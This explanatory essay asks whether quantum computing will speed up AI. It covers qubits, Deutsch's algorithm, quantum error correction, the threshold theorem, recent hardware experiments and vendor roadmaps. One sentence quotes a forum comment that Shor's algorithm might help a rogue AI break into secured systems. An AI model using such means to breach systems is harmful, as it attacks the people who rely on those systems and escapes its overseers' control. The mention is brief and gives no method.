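# Will quantum computing speed up the development of AI, and can breakthroughs in quantum algorithms be forecast?

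## What is the claim, and what does a quantum computer do?

A quantum computer stores information in physical systems small and isolated enough to follow quantum mechanics, such as single ions or superconducting circuits, and computes by changing their joint state. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Non-Physicists* (Rieffel and Polak, 2000) traces the field to Richard Feynman's observation in the early 1980s that ordinary computers cannot simulate certain quantum effects efficiently. This suggested that a computer built from those effects might solve other problems faster too, but for about a decade nobody was sure how. In 1994 Peter Shor described a quantum method for factoring whole numbers in far fewer steps than any known method for ordinary, or "classical", computers, and experimenters and theorists took up the subject in earnest.

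Modern AI uses enormous amounts of computation, which raises the question of whether quantum computers would bring more capable AI sooner. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave a short answer in a footnote to their 2012 chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. In the chapter, they consider when human-level AI might arrive and whether it would quickly lead to systems far beyond human ability. They list better hardware as one of the "accelerators". The footnote on quantum computing accompanies the sentence in which they say they expect hardware to be far more powerful in a few decades, even if chips improve more slowly than they used to.

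### The footnote and its draft

The two-sentence footnote says that quantum computing may emerge in the same period and that early worries about its feasibility "have been overcome". It adds that whether quantum computing will contribute significantly to machine intelligence is hard to predict, because progress depends heavily on "relatively unpredictable insights in quantum algorithms and hardware". Its only citation is Rieffel and Polak's 2011 textbook *Quantum Computing: A Gentle Introduction*.

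On 3 December 2011 Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), asked readers of the forum LessWrong for comments in *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2*, and the pseudonymous writer gwern quoted the draft's quantum passage in reply. Its feasibility sentence was identical to the chapter's, but the rest differed in three places. The draft had "digital intelligence" instead of "machine intelligence", called the insights "unpredictable" rather than "relatively unpredictable", and mentioned insights in algorithms only. The later addition of "and hardware" matters because, if useful machines still depend on unpredictable insights in hardware, the worries that researchers had overcome by 2012 can only have been about whether such machines were possible in principle.

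Gwern's own comment was blunter than either version. He wrote that no known quantum algorithm would directly speed up an AI, though Shor's algorithm might help a rogue AI break into secured systems. He called Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, "a nice speedup", but added that classical computers already search lists very well. He allowed one exception, the simulation of quantum systems. Unfortunately, Muehlhauser and Salamon left this comment out of the published footnote, so readers see "hard to predict" without learning that nothing useful was known so far.

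The footnote packs together three claims which can be true or false separately:

- **Feasibility.** The early doubts about whether anyone could build a quantum computer are gone.
- **Contribution.** It is hard to say whether quantum computing will help significantly with building AI.
- **Predictability.** The reason it is hard to say is that progress waits on insights nobody can schedule.

The word "because" joins the last two, and that link is somewhat doubtful. A contribution could be easy to predict even though individual discoveries are not, for instance if mathematicians had proved that no discovery could yield more than a small gain. Muehlhauser and Salamon do not treat unpredictable insight as a bar to forecasting elsewhere. Their list of accelerators also includes better classical algorithms, with chess as the example. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 at about 1.5 trillion instructions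 per second, and in 2003 Deep Junior played at the same level on a hundredth of that. Nobody could have named the ideas behind the improvement in advance, but one could still measure its overall rate.

### How far Rieffel and Polak support it

The footnote gives no page in the textbook, so it is unclear which of the three claims Muehlhauser and Salamon meant it to support. Rieffel and Polak's survey from eleven years earlier covers these same questions, though it may not reflect what they thought by 2011.

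Rieffel and Polak's survey only partly supports the footnote on feasibility. They report that people feared for some time that no one could isolate a quantum computer well enough from its surroundings to prevent decoherence, the distortion of the quantum state by stray interactions. They cite the physicist Andrew Steane's estimate that decoherence in any machine likely to be built was ten million times too strong to run Shor's algorithm, as it stood, on a 130-digit number. The invention of quantum error correction answered that fear, so the footnote is right that a serious early objection had been overcome. But in the same introduction they call it "perhaps the biggest open question" whether anyone can build a useful machine, and they expected that going from tens of qubits to hundreds would take a breakthrough. The survey doesn't support reading "overcome" to mean that only routine engineering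 remained.

The contribution claim is better supported. Rieffel and Polak did not know whether quantum computers would be useful across a wide variety of applications, or whether anyone would find an exponential speedup for a problem other than factoring. Their closing list of further algorithms is short and odd: telling two kinds of function apart, estimating a median, and weighing coins. The work closest to AI in their survey is Tad Hogg's on constraint satisfaction, a staple of early AI research in which a program must assign values to variables without breaking any rule. Although Hogg's algorithm was already written down, they say its efficiency could not be known for sure until someone had a large enough quantum computer or better tools of analysis.

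The survey's account fits the predictability claim best. It reports that Shor "surprised the world" and that error correction, which rescued the hardware, came from the algorithmic side of the field. Error correction is the stronger example because many people had thought it impossible, since ordinary error correction works by copying and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. The survey also gives a reason for caution. Grover's search method takes about $\sqrt{n}$ steps for a list of $n$ items, where a classical search needs about $n$, and theorists had already proved that no quantum method can do better, which rules out a future breakthrough on that one question.

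### Qubits, gates and measurement

Quantum algorithms depend so much on insight because of how a quantum computer works. Its unit of information is the qubit. Unlike a bit, which is either 0 or 1, a qubit can be in a weighted combination (a superposition) of 0 and 1. The weights are two complex numbers $(a, b)$, called amplitudes, which satisfy $|a|^2+|b|^2=1$. Measuring the qubit returns 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$, and leaves the qubit in the state it returned. The measurement therefore yields one ordinary bit and does not reveal $a$ and $b$.

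Rieffel and Polak describe an experiment, easy to do at home, which shows that measurement changes what is measured. It uses a strong light and three polarizing filters, each of which in effect measures the photons that reach it. A horizontal filter followed by a vertical one blocks all the light. Adding a third filter between them, set at 45 degrees, lets an eighth of the original light through, because photons that pass the middle filter leave it with a new polarization.

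Between start and measurement, gates transform the amplitudes. Every quantum gate is linear and reversible, and it keeps the squared magnitudes adding up to 1. The gate needed here is the Hadamard gate:

$$(a, b) \;\rightarrow\; \left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\; \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Applying the Hadamard gate to a qubit in state 0, that is $(1, 0)$, gives $(1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2)$. Measuring the qubit at this point gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, like tossing a fair coin. But if the gate is applied again before any measurement, the qubit returns to $(1, 0)$ and a measurement always gives 0, whereas tossing a coin a second time leaves it just as random. The difference arises because amplitudes can have opposite signs and cancel, while probabilities can only add. Here, two paths lead to the outcome 1, with amplitudes $+1/2$ and $-1/2$, which sum to zero. Physicists call this interference,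 and all quantum algorithms rely on it.

The state of two qubits has four amplitudes, one for each of the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the state of $n$ qubits has $2^n$. Most such states cannot be split into a separate state for each qubit, and qubits in a state that cannot be split this way are called entangled. In the state $(1/\sqrt2,\, 0,\, 0,\, 1/\sqrt2)$, for example, each qubit is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1, but the two results always agree. If the qubits had separate states $(a_1, b_1)$ and $(a_2, b_2)$, the amplitude of 01 would be $a_1 b_2$. For that to be zero, $a_1$ or $b_2$ must be zero. But if $a_1$ is zero then 00 cannot occur, and if $b_2$ is zero then 11 cannot occur, whereas both outcomes are possible in this state.

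### Deutsch's problem, worked through

Suppose a routine takes one bit $x$ and returns one bit $f(x)$, and nobody may look inside it. There are four possible routines. Two are constant, returning always 0 or always 1, and two are balanced, returning 0 for one input and 1 for the other. The task, which goes back to the physicist David Deutsch in 1985, is to find out whether the routine is constant or balanced. Each use of the routine is a query, meaning one request by an algorithm for a piece of its input. A classical computer needs two queries, since $f(0)$ alone is compatible with both answers, while a quantum computer needs only one.

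Because quantum gates must be reversible, the quantum version of the routine cannot overwrite $x$ with $f(x)$. It leaves $x$ in the first qubit and flips the second qubit if $f(x)=1$. This swaps the amplitudes for 00 and 01 if $f(0)=1$, and those for 10 and 11 if $f(1)=1$.

A quantum computer can query both inputs at once, but the user still learns only one value of $f$. Suppose both qubits start at 0. Applying a Hadamard gate to the first gives the state $(1/\sqrt2,\, 0,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$. If the routine is $f(x)=x$, the query changes this to $(1/\sqrt2,\, 0,\, 0,\, 1/\sqrt2)$, the entangled state from above. In a sense this state contains both values of $f$, but a measurement returns either 00 or 11 at random, so the user learns either $f(0)$ or $f(1)$ and cannot choose which. The user would learn as much by picking an input by coin toss and running the routine on a laptop.

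The circuit that works (a later and tidier form of Deutsch's own) starts with the first qubit at 0 and the second at 1, so the amplitudes are $(0, 1, 0, 0)$. Hadamard gates on both qubits turn this into $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Now comes the query. Since the two entries in each half differ only in sign, making them trade places amounts to multiplying that half by $-1$. The values of $f$ have become signs. A last Hadamard gate on the first qubit adds the two halves and subtracts them, dividing by $\sqrt2$ each time:

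| $f(0), f(1)$ | Amplitudes of 00, 01, 10, 11 after the query | After the last Hadamard gate | First qubit reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, 0, 0$ | 0 |
| 1, 1 | $-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12$ | $-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, 0, 0$ | 0 |
| 0, 1 | $\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12$ | $0, 0, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$ | 1 |
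| 1, 0 | $-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12$ | $0, 0, -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$ | 1 |

After a single query, the first qubit is certain to read 0 if the routine is constant and 1 if it is balanced.

The run gives the user one bit of information, whether $f(0)$ and $f(1)$ are equal, but doesn't reveal either value. The two constant routines end in states that differ only by an overall sign, which vanishes when the amplitudes are squared, so the measurement can't tell them apart. The same is true of the two balanced routines.

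With 30 qubits, a quantum computer can put about a billion inputs into superposition and compute $f$ on all of them in a single query. A measurement then shows only one input and its value, so if only one input is right, the chance of seeing it is one in a billion. This is the failed attempt above, and it is what the popular description of a quantum computer, as trying every answer at once and picking the best, would often amount to. To do better, someone has to find a sequence of gates that makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, without knowing in advance which answers are wrong. That requires some regularity in the problem and a trick that exploits it, and a trick for one problem usually doesn't work for the next.

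Entanglement alone is not enough either. The useless circuit produced an entangled state, while the successful one never did. Large speedups still require entanglement, because $n$ qubits that stay unentangled can be described with only $2n$ amplitudes, which a classical computer can easily track.

This fits poorly with Muehlhauser and Salamon's choice to put the subject in a footnote to a passage about faster hardware. The argument they quote there is that faster chips help partly because existing brute-force programs run faster on them. A quantum computer can run any classical program, but Rieffel and Polak say it takes "comparable" time to a classical computer, so any gain has to come from a new algorithm.

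### Queries, time and memory

Deutsch's circuit halves the number of queries, which is a quantum speedup. The term can also refer to savings in time or memory, and a saving in one of the three does not guarantee a saving in another.

Theorists often count queries because query counts permit proofs. In 1992, David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa extended the problem to inputs of $n$ bits, where $f$ is either constant or returns 1 on exactly half of its inputs. One quantum query still suffices. The size of a quantum speedup depends on what the classical computer is allowed to do. If it must be certain of its answer here, it may need $2^{n-1}+1$ queries, which is over 500 million for 30 bits. If it is allowed a tiny chance of error, it can check 21 random inputs, because the odds that a non-constant $f$ returns the same value on all of them are about one in a million.

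Users care about total running time, which includes every gate, the repetitions needed when an answer is only probable, and the work of getting data in and results out. If a quantum query takes three times as long as a classical one, Deutsch's algorithm is slower than the classical method, even though it needs one query instead of two. An algorithm that is still faster when all of this time is counted has an end-to-end advantage, which is much rarer than an advantage in queries.

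Memory is the easiest of the three to misread. Measuring 50 qubits returns only 50 bits, even though a classical computer would need about 18 million gigabytes to store their amplitudes at 16 bytes each. That figure therefore doesn't show how much data the qubits can hold. A quantum computer can save memory only if the computation can use the large state while it runs and needs little from it at the end. Gwern was slightly wrong to doubt that a quantum computer would have enough qubits to search a useful list, since 30 qubits are enough to number a billion entries. The difficulty is giving the machine fast access to the entries themselves in superposition.

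Counts of qubits are also ambiguous, because they can refer to physical or logical qubits. A physical qubit is one noisy device. A program that applies 1,000 layers of gates to 100 qubits has 100,000 opportunities for error, so it will probably fail unless the error rate is well below one in 100,000. Designers reach such low rates by encoding one reliable logical qubit in many physical ones. In Rieffel and Polak's toy example, 000 stands for 0 and 111 for 1, and comparing the qubits in pairs shows which one has flipped without revealing the stored value. An algorithm that needs 1,000 logical qubits may therefore need far more than 1,000 physical ones.

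### What would count as speeding up AI

With enough time and storage, a classical computer could track every amplitude and reproduce any quantum computation, so a quantum computer cannot compute anything that is uncomputable for a classical one. In *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, Grabowska and Gunia (2024) argue that current evidence does not support the idea that quantum machines perform "hypercomputation", meaning computation that no ordinary computer could do however long it ran. They trace speculation about a quantum-driven intelligence explosion to that misconception.

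Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, expect much more. They write that advanced AI systems will draw on quantum computation and gain abilities such as ultra-precise sensing, realistic simulation of natural phenomena and solving mathematical problems that are beyond classical computers. Neven founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has a stake in this being true. The two papers conflict less than their tone suggests, because one can deny hypercomputation and still expect large savings in time. Most of the abilities that Spiropulu and Neven name are also things an AI system could do with access to a quantum computer, and they would not necessarily make capable AI systems arrive sooner.

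An earlier footnote in the 2012 chapter raises another possibility, that early AIs might require quantum hardware. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought this would reduce the danger of a sudden abundance of cheap computing power on which to run thousands of AIs, since quantum hardware would probably be scarcer and more expensive than classical hardware. Muehlhauser shared the chapter with readers in early 2012, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*. One reader was unconvinced, and worried that if AIs did need quantum hardware, people might understand the hardware less well than the AI running on it. AI has since come a very long way on classical chips, so the remaining question is whether quantum hardware would help.

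Muehlhauser and Salamon do not say how much help would be "significant". A usable standard is material acceleration, meaning a gain large enough to bring a given level of AI capability forward noticeably, compared with spending the same money on classical computing. The comparison matters because classical computing keeps improving and anyone can buy more of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a given capability halves every year. A quantum method that halved the cost once more would bring that capability forward by a year. If the method sped up only one step that accounts for a tenth of the cost, even making that step free would cut the total by at most 10 percent and bring the capability forward by about eight weeks, ignoring the price of the quantum computer.

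Quantum computers could materially speed up AI development in three ways. They might do the arithmetic of AI faster, either in training, when a model adjusts its parameters to fit data, or in inference, when people use the finished model. They might learn better from data, needing fewer examples or finding patterns that classical methods miss. Or they might help indirectly, by producing scientific results, for example about chip materials, that lead to better classical hardware for AI. Quantum simulation, the one exception Gwern made in 2011, belongs to this third category, in which the quantum computer doesn't run an AI system.

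## Can large quantum computers be built, and when?

All three routes require a quantum computer that can run long programs without failing. By about 1997 theorists had shown that such a machine is feasible in principle. It mainly needs error correction that improves as qubits are added, which several teams have demonstrated at small scale since 2023. As of late 2026, no quantum computer could do practical work better than any classical computer could. Muehlhauser and Salamon's footnote was right about the theory, but nearly all of the experimental evidence came after it was written.

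### The doubts of the 1990s

Naru News' *What is quantum error correction* recounts that when Shor published his factoring method in 1994, many people, especially experimental physicists, expected for several reasons that errors would ruin any real quantum computation.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, objected that a quantum computer is an analogue machine. In a digital chip, every step resets a slightly wrong voltage to the standard value for 0 or 1, so small errors disappear. An amplitude can take any value, so there is no standard value to reset it to, and tiny inaccuracies in the gates would build up until the answer was useless. Landauer suggested that papers on quantum computing carry a footnote warning that the scheme "probably will not work".

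In 1995 William Unruh calculated that, because of decoherence, a quantum computation would have to finish within about $\hbar/k_BT$, where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $\hbar$ and $k_B$ are physical constants. A longer computation would need far better isolation. At a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, roughly the operating temperature of superconducting chips, this limit is less than a billionth of a second.

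Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, who ran experiments on small quantum systems in Paris, doubted that a large quantum computer could be built. In their 1996 *Physics Today* article, *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?*, they considered the first error-correcting codes too difficult to implement beyond a few qubits. They expected physicists to learn from experiments why a large machine would fail. Haroche shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on measuring and controlling single quantum systems.

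The ban on copying qubits, which seemed to rule out any remedy for errors, has a short proof. Suppose a circuit copies 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Because quantum gates are linear, the same circuit must turn a qubit with amplitudes $(a, b)$ into two qubits with amplitudes $(a, 0, 0, b)$. Two copies of the original qubit would instead have amplitudes $(a^2, ab, ab, b^2)$. The two lists match only if $a$ or $b$ is zero, so the circuit fails on every superposition.

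### Correcting errors without reading the data

The circuit that fails to copy a qubit is the first step of an error-correcting code. When extended to three qubits, it encodes one qubit in Rieffel and Polak's toy code, with amplitude $a$ for 000 and $b$ for 111. The three physical qubits hold $a$ and $b$ jointly rather than individually.

Now suppose that one of the three flips. The machine compares the first qubit with the second, and the second with the third:

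| Qubit that flipped | Resulting state | First and second | Second and third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a$ on 000, $b$ on 111 | agree | agree |
| First | $a$ on 100, $b$ on 011 | differ | agree |
| Second | $a$ on 010, $b$ on 101 | differ | differ |
| Third | $a$ on 001, $b$ on 110 | agree | differ |

Each comparison uses a helper qubit that starts at 0. One gate flips the helper if the first qubit is 1, another flips it if the second qubit is 1, and then the machine measures only the helper, which reads 1 if the two qubits differ. In every row, both parts of the superposition give the same pair of results, so the measurement reveals nothing about $a$ or $b$ and leaves them intact. The pair of results, called the syndrome, identifies the flipped qubit, and flipping that qubit again restores the state.

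The syndrome measurement also deals with small drifts, the subject of Landauer's objection, by turning a drift into either no error or a complete flip. Suppose noise turns the first qubit by an angle $\theta$ towards its flipped state. The three qubits are then in a superposition of the correct encoded state, with weight $\cos\theta$, and the state with the first qubit flipped, with weight $\sin\theta$ (omitting a phase factor that doesn't matter here). With probability $\cos^2\theta$, the comparisons show no disagreement, and the measurement leaves exactly the correct state. With probability $\sin^2\theta$, they show that the first qubit has flipped, and the measurement leaves exactly the flipped state, which one gate can repair.

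For example, a turn of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, registers as a flip 1 percent of the time when checked. Without checks, ten such turns in the same direction would add up to one radian, and the chance of finding the qubit flipped would be 71 percent. With a check after every turn, the chance of any flip occurring is about 10 percent, and the code repairs it.

If each qubit flips independently with probability $p$ between checks, the code fails only when two or three flip in the same interval, which has probability $3p^2-2p^3$. When $p$ is 1 percent, the probability of failure is about 0.03 percent.

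Qubits can also undergo phase flips, which change $(a, b)$ to $(a, -b)$ and have no counterpart in ordinary bits. The three-qubit code doesn't detect them, but Hadamard gates convert phase flips into bit flips, so a second layer of the same code can correct them. In 1995 Shor combined the two layers into a code that protects one logical qubit with nine physical ones. Two layers are enough because any error on a single qubit is a weighted combination of no error, a bit flip, a phase flip and both flips together. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) explains that a code that corrects each of these therefore corrects any error on one qubit.

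### The threshold theorem

Shor's code left a large problem unsolved, because the gates and measurements used to detect errors also introduce errors, and a badly designed check can spread one fault across several qubits. Between 1996 and 1998 several groups, including Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, proved that error correction can still work if the physical error rate is below a certain fixed value. This result, the threshold theorem, means that a quantum computer below that error rate can run for any length of time with a modest increase in size.

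The original argument nests codes inside codes. Take a code that survives any single fault. It fails only if two faults combine, so its error rate is roughly $cp^2$, where $p$ is the physical error rate and $c$ is the number of harmful pairs of faults. Now build the same code again, using these logical qubits in place of the physical ones. After $k$ levels, the error rate is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{c}\,(cp)^{2^k}$$

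The threshold is $1/c$, or 1 percent if $c$ is 100. In that case, a machine with a physical error rate of 0.1 percent would reach one error in ten thousand after the first level, one in a million after the second and one in ten billion after the third. At a physical rate of 2 percent, the extra qubits would instead raise the error rate to 4 percent after the first level and 16 percent after the second.

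This answers Landauer's and Unruh's objections in principle. The computation no longer has to finish before the qubits decohere, as long as the machine detects and removes errors faster than they occur.

The theorem depends on assumptions about the noise and the machine. The simplest proofs assume that each fault hits one or a few neighbouring qubits, independently of other faults, and that the error rate does not rise as the machine grows. They also assume that the machine can operate on many qubits at once, can keep supplying fresh qubits for the checks, and has a classical computer that interprets syndromes quickly enough. Later proofs allow some correlation between faults if it weakens with distance and time. No proof covers noise that often strikes a large part of the machine at once.

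### How many qubits does this take?

Most experiments on superconducting chips use the surface code, which came out of work by the physicist Alexei Kitaev in the late 1990s. It arranges $d^2$ data qubits in a square, with $d^2-1$ helper qubits between them, each comparing up to four neighbours. Google's *AlphaQubit tackles one of quantum computing’s biggest challenges* describes the smallest useful version, which has nine data qubits and eight helpers. The number $d$ is the code's distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can turn one valid encoded state into another without leaving a trace. A code with distance $d$ corrects any $(d-1)/2$ errors, so at least $(d+1)/2$ must coincide to defeat it. This is where the exponent comes from in the usual approximation for the logical error rate:

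$$p_L \approx A\left(\frac{p}{p_{th}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

Here $p$ is the physical error rate, $p_{th}$ is the threshold, which is around 1 percent for the surface code, and $A$ is a constant that depends on the hardware. Raising $d$ by 2 multiplies the logical error by $p/p_{th}$. If the physical error rate is half the threshold, each such step halves the logical error. Going from $d=7$ to $d=27$ takes ten steps, which cuts the logical error by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. Each logical qubit then needs 1,457 physical qubits instead of 97, about fifteen times as many. These counts come from the formula $2d^2-1$, which matches the 97 and 721 physical qubits that *Efficient foundation decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computing* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives for distances 7 and 19.

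A thousandfold gain isn't enough for long programs. A computation with 1,000 logical qubits and a billion rounds of error correction has a trillion opportunities to fail. The next table shows what it takes to reach one error in a trillion rounds, starting from an error rate of 0.14 percent at distance 7, about what the best superconducting chip achieved in 2024.

| Reduction in logical error per step of 2 in $d$ | Distance needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
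|---|---|---|
| 2.14 times | 63 | 7,937 |
| 4 times | 39 | 3,041 |
| 10 times | 27 | 1,457 |

Better physical qubits would therefore greatly reduce the number needed. If engineers raise the error reduction factor from about 2 to 10, they need less than a fifth as many. The table probably understates this benefit, because it holds the starting error fixed, while better qubits would lower that too.

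### What the experiments found

To test the formula, a team prepares a logical qubit in a known state, repeats the checks for many rounds and then reads the qubit out. A classical program called a decoder uses the syndromes to work out which errors probably occurred. The team counts how often the corrected answer is still wrong, then repeats the experiment with a larger code. If the larger code gives wrong answers less often, the hardware's error rate is below the threshold.

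In 2023 Google's quantum group compared surface codes of distance 3 and 5 and found almost no difference, with errors of about 3.0 and 2.9 percent per round. In 2024 it compared distances 3, 5 and 7 on a new superconducting chip named Willow, and the error fell by a factor of 2.14 at each step, according to Naru News. At distance 7 the error was about 0.14 percent per round, according to HackerNoon's *Quantum Computers*, and the logical qubit was more than twice as reliable as the physical qubits that make it up. Encoding a qubit would be pointless if it made the qubit less reliable. If the factor of 2.14 held up to distance 27, the error would fall to a little under one in a million rounds.

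Other kinds of hardware followed. Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025) reports that a Harvard-led team used 448 neutral atoms and lasers to run circuits with dozens of layers of error correction below the threshold. Dolev Bluvstein, the lead author, called the architecture "conceptually scalable" but said that many technical challenges remain before anyone has a machine with millions of qubits. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the company Atom Computing also saw logical errors fall with size, using a code related to the surface code.

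The best published result by late 2026 came from Quantinuum. Its Helios machine has 98 qubits, each a charged barium atom, and can move the atoms so that any two can interact directly. In October 2026 Quantinuum tested a colour code, another error-correcting code, at distances 3, 5 and 7, using 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports that errors fell twelvefold on average at each step, to about five per million rounds at the largest size. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* compares this with 772 per million for Willow. That is about half the 0.14 percent given above, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but Helios's error rate is more than 100 times lower than Willow's. However, trapped-ion machines like Helios run their operations much more slowly than superconducting chips.

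Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would give 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. The arithmetic is correct. Getting from five in a million to one in a trillion takes six or seven more twelvefold reductions, which means a code distance of 19 or 21, and a colour code of that size needs roughly 270 to 330 physical qubits per logical qubit. But the projection assumes that errors will keep falling twelvefold for at least six more steps, on a machine three hundred times larger than Helios, and the team has tested only two steps.

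IBM reported a less flattering result in the same month. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes running surface codes of distance 3 and 5 on a chip named ibm_phoenix. The chip's average error rates were below the threshold, yet the larger code gained much less than theory and simulation had predicted because of a few poor qubits. The researchers worked around this by removing up to three qubits from the larger code. Other groups have seen the same problem. Average error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a large chip will work, and manufacturers also have to worry about the worst qubits.

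### From memory to computation

These numbers come mainly from storing a logical qubit, which is easier than computing with it. On Helios, a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000 uses, more than ten times the error rate for storage. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, who was not involved in the work, called the result an impressive advance but said it remains to be seen whether errors stay this low in more complex operations. The company QuEra has cut the ratio of physical to logical qubits to about 2 to 1, but only for storage, and *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* warns that moving from protected storage to protected computation still requires substantial work.

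Most quantum error-correcting codes make some gates easier to perform than others. In the surface code, a machine can carry out many gates with simple operations on the encoded qubits, but these gates alone are not enough for general computing, and a classical computer can efficiently simulate circuits that use only them. The machine also needs a gate such as the T gate, which usually requires specially prepared extra qubits. The Toffoli gate, a three-qubit operation common in quantum arithmetic, requires several T gates, so researchers often count Toffoli gates to estimate the resources a program would need.

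IBM and the University of Chicago ran a larger computation with weaker protection. They used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and the encoding made errors about ten times rarer, according to UA.News' *IBM выполнила сложное квантовое вычисление за 15 минут*. The run took around 15 minutes, while the leading classical methods would have needed an impractically long time. However, the method relied on detecting errors and throwing away the runs that contained them. The share of clean runs shrinks quickly as programs get longer, so this does not scale like real error correction. The task, sampling from a random-looking distribution, also has no direct practical use. The result is good evidence that quantum hardware can do things classical hardware can't, but weak evidence that a useful machine is close.

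### The remaining sceptics

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts the threshold theorem but doubts that real hardware can meet its conditions. He conjectures that errors on entangled qubits are inherently correlated, and that no amount of engineering will reduce the noise enough to make good logical qubits. Experiments can test this conjecture, and the results since 2024 count heavily against it, since logical errors fell as the codes grew, roughly as one would expect if correlations were weak. Kalai has questioned the reliability of Google's data, so it matters that teams using atoms and ions have found the same pattern. A defender could still argue that the harmful correlations appear only in larger machines, or in computations more complex than storage.

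Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, made a different argument in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. A useful machine with 1,000 qubits would have $2^{1000}$ amplitudes, or about $10^{300}$, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. He thought it absurd that anyone could keep so many continuous quantities under control. The usual reply is that operators only have to control the qubits and gates, whose number grows modestly, and that the syndrome measurements turn continuous drifts into a list of discrete faults. Describing the joint outcome of 1,000 coin tosses also takes $2^{1000}$ probabilities, although the coins are easy to toss. Dyakonov had better reason to doubt that engineers could make thousands of gates precise enough at the same time, as the trouble with ibm_phoenix shows.

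The Russian physicist Ilya Semerikov told the news agency TASS in December 2024 that the demonstrations so far looked unconvincing. In TASS's *Заведующий лабораторией РАН Семерико рассказал о развитии квантовых компьютеров*, he says that error correction will work properly only when two-qubit operations are at least 99.99999 percent reliable, or at most one failure in ten million. This seems too strict, because error correction is meant to get reliable results from unreliable parts, and Willow showed a clear benefit from it with operations that failed thousands of times more often. More reliable operations would certainly reduce the number of qubits needed.

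Noise can also break the theorem's assumptions in less dramatic ways. MuyComputer's *Descubren por qué los errores "persisten" en los ordenadores cuánticos* (2025) reports on an Australian-led study that reconstructed how errors evolve in superconducting processors. The researchers found that errors can persist, so that faults at different moments of a computation are correlated. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the correlations fade, since the stronger versions of the theorem tolerate short-lived ones.

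Rare bursts of errors that hit many qubits at once are more worrying. Besides its surface codes, Google's group tested a simpler code, at distances up to 29, that guards against only one type of flip. These bursts limited the code's performance and occurred about once an hour, or once in three billion rounds. Making the code larger does not help against an event that overwhelms all of it. To run a program for days, engineers would have to prevent the bursts or contain their damage, for instance by spreading each logical qubit over several chips.

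### The reports of errors that correction cannot remove

In November 2026 the Russian site 72news.ru, citing the newspaper Vzglyad, reported that physicists had run into errors that cannot be removed during quantum error correction, and that this put the practical use of quantum computers in doubt. The claim is one sentence at the end of an article on another subject. It includes no researchers' names, paper, machine or error rate, so there is no result to assess. On its own, it should not change anyone's estimate of whether or when large quantum computers can be built.

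The word "uncorrectable" is also misleading, because every finite code leaves some errors uncorrected. Helios's record of about five errors per million rounds is a count of uncorrectable errors. *Measure Now, Mitigate Later* (2026) uses the word for the logical errors that will remain in early machines because they can run only codes of moderate size. These errors limit how long a program a particular machine can run, and a larger code would reduce them. The paper proposes cancelling some of their effect by processing the measurement results afterwards, which requires more runs.

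A true error floor, which larger codes do not lower, is more serious. *Photon-stimulated decay of $\chi$-matched ancillas causes unheralded bit flips in bosonic codes* (2026) describes one in a design that stores quantum information in microwave oscillations and checks it with a superconducting circuit. The checking circuit sometimes causes bit flips without warning. The paper projects that this part of the logical error grows in proportion to the code distance, and that making the oscillations last longer hardly helps. Estimates that this design could reach one logical error in 100,000 or better assumed idealised gates. The paper estimates that the bit flips must first become a hundred to a thousand times rarer, and names a different type of gate that might achieve this. The finding counts against one way of building the checks, and doesn't carry over to ions, neutral atoms or ordinary surface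 codes.

### When might a useful machine arrive?

S&P Global's *Momentum meets innovation* (2026) found that most major hardware companies aim to build a fault-tolerant machine between 2027 and 2030. Quantinuum expects its Apollo machine by 2029. IBM plans a machine called Starling for 2029 and a larger one, Blue Jay, for 2033, according to Herald Business' *The wires, not the qubits, were holding quantum computers back*. IBM's published targets are 200 logical qubits for Starling and 2,000 for Blue Jay. But IonQ, one of the better-known companies, was only about to begin developing its first logical qubit in August 2026.

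The record of such dates is mixed. IBM promised in 2020 to build chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it delivered all three on time. By qubit count, the industry has passed the point where Rieffel and Polak expected it to need a breakthrough. But these were physical qubits, too noisy for long programs. Dates for error correction have slipped much further. In a 2004 roadmap for the US government, a panel of American researchers set targets of repeatedly correcting a logical qubit by 2007 and nesting one error-correcting code inside another by 2012. Experimenters first corrected a logical qubit repeatedly against both bit and phase flips in about 2021, some fourteen years late. Current roadmaps start from much better evidence, since companies can now extrapolate from measured error rates, but 2029 is still best treated as an early date.

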